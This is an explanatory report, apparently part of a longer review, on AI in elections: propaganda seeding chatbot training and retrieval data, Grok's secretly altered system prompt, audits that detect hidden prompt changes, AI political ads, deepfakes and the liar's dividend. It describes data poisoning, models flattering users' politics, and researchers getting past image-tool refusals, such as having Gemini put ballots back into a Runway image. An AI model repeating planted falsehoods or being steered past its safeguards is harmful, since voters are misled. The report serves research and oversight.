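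For a swarm to change public opinion in this way, its operators must first create varied identities, which they already do. Readers must then mistake these identities for real people. The Reddit experiment suggests this can happen, at least in one forum and with researchers checking each comment. Readers must also conclude that most people hold the view, and then change their own as a result. None of the campaigns described here has demonstrated these last two steps.

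Schroeder and colleagues expect people to follow their peers more than evidence. This is in tension with experiments on chatbots, in which factual claims seemed to account for most of the persuasion. Two of the paper's co-authors, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, ran some of those experiments. Both ideas could be true, because each person in the chatbot studies talked with a single, openly argumentative chatbot and had no crowd to follow. A direct test would show people the same arguments from one account and from many.

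The larger harms are more speculative. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI swarms could harass critics into silence, or spread enough doubt about courts and election authorities that voters would accept a postponed election. They also warn that campaigns could plant text for AI models to learn from, which would then reach the public through chatbots. The extent of these harms would depend on whether platforms continue to promote coordinated posts and reward engagement over authenticity.

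People may also adapt, for instance by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets. Relying on outlets works only if they know who is writing for them, and the Iranian operators succeeded by exploiting that trust. Suspicion also does harm. Some operators may welcome exposure because it leaves people unsure whom to believe, and people can dismiss a real person with an unpopular opinion as a bot.

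## Who can change what chatbots tell the public?

The company that runs a chatbot has the most direct control over its answers, because it can change the chatbot's instructions in minutes without telling anyone. Outsiders can influence the answers only through the text the model learns from or looks up. Russian propagandists have gotten false claims into answers this way, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. Researchers can often detect that a chatbot's answers have changed, but they can seldom tell why, and they know very little about the effect on readers.

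### Training and retrieval

Outside text can shape a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. What a model learns in training stays with it until its developer trains it again. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web when someone asks a question, adds text from some of the pages to the question, and writes its answer from both. A page published in the morning can therefore affect an answer that afternoon, but its influence ends once the chatbot stops finding it.

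Governments already influence chatbots' training, probably without intending to. China's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers print as ordinary articles. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of a large public training dataset for documents that shared long passages with these articles or with material from a Communist Party study app. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

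The researchers then gave a small open model extra training on the scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, its Chinese-language answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version with the most extra training answered that China was a democracy.

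Companies do not disclose what their commercial models are trained on, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in different languages. People who saw unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5 answers judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese to be more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose each language about equally often. Across 37 other countries, models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. That pattern could have other causes, such as patriotism among people who write in the language, but the training experiment makes state media a likely part of the explanation.

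State media are a small part of the web in English and a much larger part in some other languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media of every kind made up only 0.19% of pages in English web data in 2025. State media accounted for 17.8% of pages in Uyghur. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but the latest rise came mainly from independent public broadcasters blocking the programs that collect training data.

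Li and his co-authors also tested retrieval, using questions about territorial disputes. When they supplied a model with a country's state media, its answers shifted towards that country's claims. English-language outlets, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect.

### A fake accuser in Texas

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. Lead Stories published *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) on 21 October, after the man whose name the video used said he was not the person in it.

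That morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, all repeated the false claim. Jessica Brandt, a former American intelligence official, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The claim almost certainly entered the answers through retrieval, since the models had finished training before the video existed. Yet the pages AI Overview cited did not mention the matter, so a reader who followed the links would have found nothing to confirm or refute the claim.

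The question was awkward because the video did accuse Talarico. A good answer also had to mention that the accuser was probably fake, but few pages contained that information yet. Researchers call this gap a data void. Search engines have had the same problem with breaking news for years.

Brandt argues that the chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her point about authority is plausible, but there is no evidence for the broader audience. NewsGuard showed how the tools answered when asked about the claim, but nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many voters asked. Many of those who did had probably heard the accusation already. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them.

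### The Pravda network and missing sources

A much larger Russian effort may have been aimed at AI from the start. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of more than 190 websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to flood training data rather than to reach human readers, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". The network's sites were removed from the training data for the model described in that paper.

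In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It had found a similar rate the year before, when it asked chatbots about stories from fake local news sites run by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reports that the chatbots often cited those sites as reliable sources.

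Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different result. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times each in Britain and four times each in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

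The researchers found that the citations of Pravda sites came from narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, which the network had covered and reputable outlets had not. If grooming had worked, they reasoned, the sites would have appeared in answers to many kinds of question, so they concluded that chatbots cite such sites when there is little else to find. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as false.

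This is good evidence that people who ask ordinary questions will rarely see Pravda material. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. The grooming and data-void explanations also overlap, because an operator who publishes thousands of stories that nobody else covers is filling data voids and may be creating them.

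A newer test supports the missing-sources explanation but found more failures. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked chatbots about 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each claim both neutrally and as if it were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

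| Test | Questions and chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | 57 questions, 10 chatbots | 32% of answers spread a falsehood |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 33% repeated a falsehood |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, 4 chatbots | 5% supported a falsehood |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions, 6 chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk, including muddled answers |

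These figures do not form a trend, because each test used different questions and defined failure differently. Google objected to the latest test, saying that such questions are rare and that some of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines for comparison. Chatbots left a false claim wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries at the top of search results did so more often than chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Propaganda may therefore reach people more easily through these summaries than through chatbots.

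When Claude failed to debunk a claim, its answer was more likely to include state-aligned sources. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Some chatbots still use sources that governments have tried to block. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported that chatbots were citing an outlet under European Union sanctions.

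### What a campaign can do openly

Businesses already pay specialists to track what chatbots tell customers about their products and to publish pages that chatbots are likely to retrieve. This practice, often called generative engine optimisation, grew out of work to get websites to the top of search results. A political campaign can use the same method. Its staff could ask several chatbots the same questions about the candidate each week, note which sites the answers draw on, and then rewrite the campaign's own pages or seek coverage on those sites.

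One more web page would make little difference to what chatbots say about a presidential candidate, because thousands already exist. A candidate for county judge may have only a website and a few local news stories, so the campaign could write much of what a chatbot finds. Claude's users were also more likely to want voting advice on such races.

The evidence that this works is indirect. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Waight and colleagues found signs that official vaccination schedules influence models too. Neither result concerns candidates, so the benefit to a campaign could be anything from negligible to large.

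A campaign that publishes an accurate page under its own name is doing ordinary campaigning. Putting the same material on a site that looks independent comes closer to the hidden influence described earlier, because a chatbot may then present a candidate's promotion as neutral information. Even an openly partisan page can have this effect if the chatbot's answer doesn't name its source.

### Grok and its owner

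A company can directly change what its chatbot tells the public by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used on X. Grok began replying to unrelated questions with posts about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white South Africans are being systematically exterminated. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process but did not disclose who was responsible.

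xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources. Soon after the May incident, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not said whether the cause was the same.

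xAI's explanation may be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the company never released the altered prompt (Kröger and Barkett, 2025, *Don't Change My View*).

People noticed the change because it was clumsy and produced strange replies about South Africa. They would have been less likely to notice an instruction that affected only answers about immigration or made one candidate sound slightly more competent. Publishing system prompts makes that kind of steering harder to hide, but a company can also steer a model through its training data, guidelines for human raters, filters or choice of sources. An outsider usually can't tell which of these produced a given answer.

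Governments can change what chatbots tell the public through official policy. Chinese regulations require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. These regulations are public, but someone reading a chatbot's answer may not know what it omits.

### What audits can detect

Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test that can detect a hidden change in a chatbot's instructions from its answers alone. For example, an auditor might ask a chatbot the same five political questions many times in May and again in June. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to answers with similar meanings. The auditor then averages the lists for each month and measures the distance between the two averages.

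Some gap will appear by chance because chatbots vary their wording. The auditor therefore randomly shuffles the answers to each question between the two months many times, measuring the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

In one trial of the test, the researchers secretly gave models a belief in a conspiracy theory, told them not to mention it, and asked only general political questions. The test caught at least 61 of 62 such changes in each of three models, with no more than one false alarm. It also caught every change when the researchers added a conservative Christian slant to Grok 4's long published prompt, though they tried only one version of that slant.

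The test is almost too sensitive, since even a typing error in the prompt can trigger it. It cannot identify the direction of a change or the reason for it. It also needs answers from before the change, so comparing May with June will not reveal a slant that was there from the beginning, such as one from state media in training data.

Audits that measure political direction can also miss changes when they count refusals as neutral. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked for an opinion. He scored answers on abortion from 0 (most restrictive) to 10 (most permissive). Many audits would score a refusal as 5. If a chatbot refuses to answer 90 of 100 people and gives the other ten answers that score 0, its average is 4.5, which looks moderate.

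A change in Grok could have gone unnoticed in roughly this way. With refusals counted as neutral, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 in July. But when strongly liberal users pressed Grok 3 for an answer, its answers averaged 9.2, close to what they presumably wanted to hear. Grok 4.3's answers to such users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, while it still agreed with strong conservatives, giving them answers that averaged 0.83.

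Timoneda notes that the shift fits the public statements of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, but that his data cannot show whether anyone intended it. Other researchers cannot repeat the comparison from scratch because Grok 3 is no longer available. Timoneda could make it only because he had saved the earlier conversations.

### From answers to beliefs

All these audits measure what a chatbot writes, not what readers conclude from it. In NPR's test, Meta AI was asked about a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, then added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Someone who read only the opening would probably believe the claim, while someone who reached the sixth paragraph might not, and the test did not measure how many people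 read that far.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on chatbots that argue a case, including the eight-week trial in which covert asides barely changed opinions. A short false answer to a factual question could have more influence than an aside, because the reader asked for it, or less than a long argument, because it contains only one or two claims. Researchers could measure this influence by showing some people the false answer and others an accurate one, asking both groups what they believe a week later, and then correcting the false answer. They would still need usage data from the companies to estimate how many people receive such answers in ordinary life.

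## What have AI-made images, videos and advertisements done in elections?

AI-made images and videos have become ordinary campaign material in the United States, but there is no good evidence that they have changed the result of an election. In experiments, deepfakes fool many people, about as many as false headlines do. Deepfakes may do more harm by giving people a reason to doubt genuine recordings, and politicians can exploit that doubt.

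### The 2024 elections

Image, audio and video generators had become widely available since the 2020 presidential election, and many people expected a flood of convincing fakes in 2024. In January of that year, New Hampshire voters received a robocall that used a voice resembling President Joe Biden's and urged them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*).

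The expected flood of AI-made election content did not come. Siwei Lyu, a digital media forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, told Poynter (2024) that AI's impact may have seemed muted because "traditional formats were still more effective".

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examines cases from WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from government reprisals. In the deceptive cases, they judged that someone could have made much the same thing cheaply without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation on politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified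 around major elections that year.

These reviews cover only fakes that somebody noticed, so they could miss a recording that circulated in private messages. They also count fakes without measuring their effects.

### $187 million of advertisements

Political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The 2024 total was therefore less than about $62,000.

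The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, counted AI advertisements through the year. In May it had identified 33, with about $20 million spent on them. Twenty of the 33 had first appeared since the beginning of April, according to the group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that it had found 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. The count reached 220 in October, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

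These sums are what advertisers paid to show the advertisements, which may have cost very little to make. They cover any advertisement that AI generated or enhanced, so the $187 million was not necessarily spent on deepfakes. The sums are also small compared with other political spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising in Senate races at $463 million in two weeks from late September, more than three times the $137 million that the project had counted for AI advertisements up to then.

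Republican candidates and groups placed most of the AI-made advertisements. In September, they accounted for 80% of the advertisements and 83% of the spending, compared with 11% and 14% for the Democratic side. Deck gives the Republican share of advertisements as 90% after the election. Part of the gap could arise because a talking deepfake of an opponent is easier to spot than an AI-made background. But the gap also fits what party staff told reporters. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats had barely used AI in advertisements, and that many of their operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs.

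Most of the advertisements did not disclose that they used AI, and disclosure became less common as spending rose. The share without a disclaimer grew from 52% in May to 69% in September, when those advertisements accounted for 78% of the spending. In October the share was above 70%, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Yet more than 30 states had some law on AI media in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

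The true share without a disclaimer is probably even higher. The Wesleyan researchers find AI advertisements through news reports, by searching for disclaimers, and by looking for AI visuals themselves. They are more likely to miss an advertisement without a disclaimer, because it is counted only if a journalist or researcher recognises the AI in it. The group describes its totals as underestimates for the same reason.

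### Caricature and deception

Some of these advertisements probably fooled few viewers into thinking they were real footage. In the Republican primary for governor of Georgia, Brad Raffensperger's campaign showed his opponents firing guns wildly into the air. A rival, Burt Jones, ran an entirely AI-generated advertisement in which an opponent inflated a hot air balloon with his own breath. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes both.

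An obvious joke can still mislead people about what a candidate thinks. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, made an AI video of Texas Senate candidate James Talarico wearing a dress and singing about transgender children to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. The video drew millions of views online. Viewers presumably knew the performance was fake, but they couldn't easily tell how closely the lyrics matched his views. Tuquero (2026) judged in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* that such advertisements distorted his views.

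Other uses were less conspicuous. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who ran for the same Texas seat, used AI to make a crowd look larger in an advertisement. Such an image misleads people about how much support a candidate has, as invented commenters on a forum do. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, posted a fairly sophisticated video that turned his primary opponent, Wesley Hunt, into a "show dog" and did not disclose that it used AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

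Some experts fear that an advertisement can leave an emotional impression even on people who know it is synthetic, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). There is some experimental support for this. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the video when judging the person's guilt even after a warning that it was fake, including some who said they believed the warning. The person in the video was a stranger, though. Voters already have opinions about well-known candidates, so a fake of one may influence them less.

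### What chatbots will make, and what they recognise

People outside campaigns can also make election fakes. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the results.

The researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about elections, based on the biographies and social media posts of people who deny election results. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed, but they made smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

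Every image, video and audio tool the researchers tested produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, or a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, made a scene of someone tampering with post but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then gave that image to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did.

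One version of ChatGPT offered to label a fake Homeland Security memo as fictional and refused to remove the label, but a faster version removed it on request.

The October tests gave mixed results. ChatGPT now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons, and OpenAI had closed the gap between its fast and slow versions. But Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

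The researchers also gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made. A chatbot in a new conversation usually has no record of what it made in an earlier one, so it has to judge from the picture unless the company has given it a way to read a hidden mark in the file. Chatbots still failed in a later test, conducted after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools.

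The tests show what a determined person can get from these tools, but fakes that researchers make in private don't deceive anyone. Chatbots' failures to recognize fakes may matter more in ordinary use. A voter who is unsure about a picture might reasonably ask a chatbot, and these tests suggest that the answer could make the voter more confident in a fake.

### Why lost races are poor evidence

Before the midterms, political strategists said that AI videos could be persuasive and saved time and money (The Express Tribune, 2026). The mood changed after Republicans, who had placed most of the AI advertisements, lost heavily and Talarico won his race in Texas despite being one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often. Javaid (2026) also reports, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NPR), that Republican strategists thought campaigns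 were still learning how to use AI.

Election results alone cannot establish whether the headline is right, because measuring an advertisement's effect requires comparing the result with what would have happened without it. For example, a candidate might lose with 47% of the vote after running AI advertisements when he would have got 46% without them, so the advertisements helped him even though he lost. Similarly, Talarico's victory does not show whether the deepfakes reduced his margin or increased it by annoying voters who then turned out for him.

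Comparing many races does not solve the problem, because campaigns choose whom to attack. Suppose ten strong candidates are each heading for 52% of the vote and ten weak ones for 45%. Opponents run AI advertisements against only the strong candidates, which lowers each one's share by one point. The strong candidates then average 51%, and the weak ones still average 45%. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that the advertisements had raised their targets' share by six points, when they had lowered it by one.

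The same mistake can make a deepfake look powerful. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and some commentators called it the first election that a deepfake had swung. But much else was happening in Slovak politics that month, so we can't judge the recording's effect from the defeat, just as we can't judge the effect of the advertisements in Texas from Talarico's victory.

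### An experiment that could tell

Researchers would need to decide at random who sees an advertisement. A good design would have three groups:

- people who see the AI-made advertisement;
- people who see an advertisement with the same script, made with actors or ordinary footage;
- people who see something unrelated to politics.

Comparing the first and third groups shows the effect of the advertisement, and comparing the first and second shows the effect of using AI to make it. An election result could not isolate the effect of using AI.

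Such an experiment would be quick and fairly cheap to run in a survey. To study actual votes, a campaign could show the advertisement online in some randomly chosen precincts and not in others, then compare the official results. But few campaigns in a close race would willingly withhold an advertisement from some of the voters they want to reach.

The main difficulty is that ordinary political advertisements have very small effects, so an experiment needs many people to detect them. If about half of voters support the candidate, a survey that asks each person once needs roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one percentage point, and about 157,000 for half a point. Asking people for their views both before and after the advertisement reduces these numbers considerably, as does asking for a rating instead of a vote. Even so, a study with a few hundred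 people in each group could easily miss a real but modest effect.

Comparing matched advertisements would also miss any effect of AI enabling more candidates to advertise. If AI makes a good advertisement much cheaper, a candidate for a minor office might run one instead of none. Even if it were no more persuasive than a conventional advertisement, it could reach voters who would otherwise have heard nothing from that candidate.

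### Do deepfakes deceive more than text?

Experiments give limited support to the idea that deepfakes are a uniquely powerful form of misinformation. Many people expected them to be, because a video seems harder to doubt than a written report.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether deepfake videos deceive people more often than fake audio or text. They worked with professionals to make deepfakes of an American politician in invented scandals and placed them in a simulated news feed. Other participants learned of the same scandals from an audio recording or a headline. Across two experiments with about 5,700 people, the deepfakes convinced nearly half of viewers that the event had happened, and the audio and text versions convinced people about as often.

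When researchers asked people to tell deepfakes from real videos, party loyalty strongly affected how people judged the real videos but had no comparable effect on how they judged the deepfakes. People tended to dismiss real footage that embarrassed their own party.

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Chloe Wittenberg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2021) used 72 ordinary political clips and showed each of 7,609 participants a clip, a detailed transcript or neither. People were more likely to believe an event had occurred if they saw it on video than if they read a transcript, but video's advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller.

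The two studies had somewhat different results on belief, perhaps because one tested invented scandals about a single politician and the other tested real clips on many subjects. Both found that video was not much more persuasive than text. This is consistent with the chatbot experiments, in which written claims accounted for most of the persuasion.

Both studies predate the best current video generators. Better fakes might deceive more people, but probably not many more, because Barari and his co-authors found that even real videos were only sometimes more credible than deepfakes. If people doubt a real video because its content seems unlikely or unwelcome, they will doubt a technically perfect fake for the same reason. The experiments also could not test whether video attracts more attention than text, because the researchers chose what participants saw. On a real social media feed, a striking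 video might attract many more viewers than a headline would.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, even if no deepfake of them exists. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit. Thousands of people had attended, and other photographs and videos showed the same crowd, so reporters could easily refute him. By 2026, a similar accusation about Crockett's advertisement would have been true, and each real case like this makes the next false accusation more believable.

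In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured how much politicians benefit from claiming that true stories are false. In five survey experiments, they presented more than 15,000 American adults with reports of real gaffes and scandals involving politicians. Some participants then read a response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. These denials either played on uncertainty, by suggesting that people can no longer know what is true, or blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters.

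Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party. They also worked better than an apology or silence, which gives politicians an incentive to lie. But this was true mainly when participants had read about the scandal, and the denials had little effect on those who had watched a video of it.

That exception is reassuring, but it may not last. Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments before realistic video generators were widely available, when "that video is fake" was a fairly implausible excuse. People who have since seen dozens of AI-made videos of politicians might find it easier to accept. Repeating the video experiment today would help test this.

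The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media. A politician can apparently escape blame for one story without making people more suspicious of news as a whole, at least after a single denial.

### Trust in genuine news

In a Marist poll in March 2026, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that Americans were already losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI was making this worse.

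Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick's *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) found an early sign that deepfakes may lower trust in news on social media by leaving people unsure what is real. They showed about 2,000 people in Britain a well-known video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. The full version reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice, but two shorter versions do not. The shorter versions did not clearly deceive more people than the full one, but they left more people unsure whether the video was real. People who felt unsure trusted news on social media less. The evidence that uncertainty lowered their trust is weaker, because the researchers did not assign uncertainty at random, and people who already distrust such news may be more inclined to feel unsure.

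Warnings about deepfakes can also cause doubt. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning made participants no better at spotting manipulated videos, but more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones.

When most political videos are genuine, general suspicion can lead people to reject more real videos than fakes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 videos are deepfakes, and a careful viewer identifies 90% of the fakes but also rejects 5% of the real videos. The viewer rejects 90 fakes and 495 real videos, so about 85% of the rejected videos are real. A viewer who becomes more suspicious after a warning can catch at most ten more fakes, but may reject hundreds more real videos.

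People can respond to doubt more usefully by turning to a source they consider reliable. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues (2025), reports a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The researchers showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. These readers' trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% in the following days, and after five months they were slightly more likely to have kept their subscriptions.

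Participants trusted the newspaper less but read it more. This would make sense if they thought that every outlet had become less reliable, and that a careful newspaper had declined less than the rest. However, these participants already read a respected newspaper. Someone who gets news mainly from short videos by strangers may have no such outlet to turn to, and could respond to the same doubt by believing whichever videos suit their side.

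## Why are unintended consequences treated as a separate kind of risk?

Researchers treat unintended consequences separately because stopping people who want to do harm does not prevent harm that comes from ordinary use, competition or many small choices. They disagree about what counts as unintended, particularly when a company keeps selling a product after learning that it does harm.

### From Merton to structural risk

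The American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote the classic essay on why deliberate action so often has results that nobody foresaw, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, in 1936. Sometimes people lack the knowledge to predict a result, or they wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may also want the immediate result so much that they ignore the others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", or their values may demand an action whatever its consequences. A public prediction can also change people's behaviour so that the prediction doesn't come true.

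These causes are easy to find in the AI industry. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people because a few hundred testers liked it is assuming that what worked before will work again. Ignoring complaints after the release because the number of users is growing is an example of the immediacy of interest.

Merton used the word "unanticipated", which is narrower than "unintended". A doctor who prescribes a drug may know that it will make some patients drowsy without intending that effect. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns effects like this, which people foresaw but did not intend.

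By the late 2010s, people working on AI policy usually divided the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out a great deal because it considers only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions.

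One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped a crisis become a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by imagining a change in one person's behaviour. Taking a weapon away from a malicious user would prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer would prevent an accident. In a structural case, the danger would be about the same whichever individual behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

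AI could change the structure, for instance by making it easier to track another country's nuclear submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then escalate early in a crisis, even if it had only defensive aims and no AI system malfunctioned. Existing structures also affect how people build AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They did so because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project.

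The Uber case also shows how the perspectives overlap. One engineer who insisted on keeping the car's emergency braking enabled might have prevented the death, so it was an accident by the one-person test. But everyone else on the project, and Uber's competitors, would still have faced the same pressures.

### The decision tree, question by question

Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms by who is accountable. They ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created an AI technology, stopping at the first "no", which determines the type of risk.

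| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms set off a stock market crash |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot becomes hugely popular |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant gradually makes its users distrust each other |
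| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable feature despite warnings from staff |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Someone adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |

If the answer to the last question is yes, the risk is the sixth type, state weaponization, as when a government builds drones to kill people in a war.

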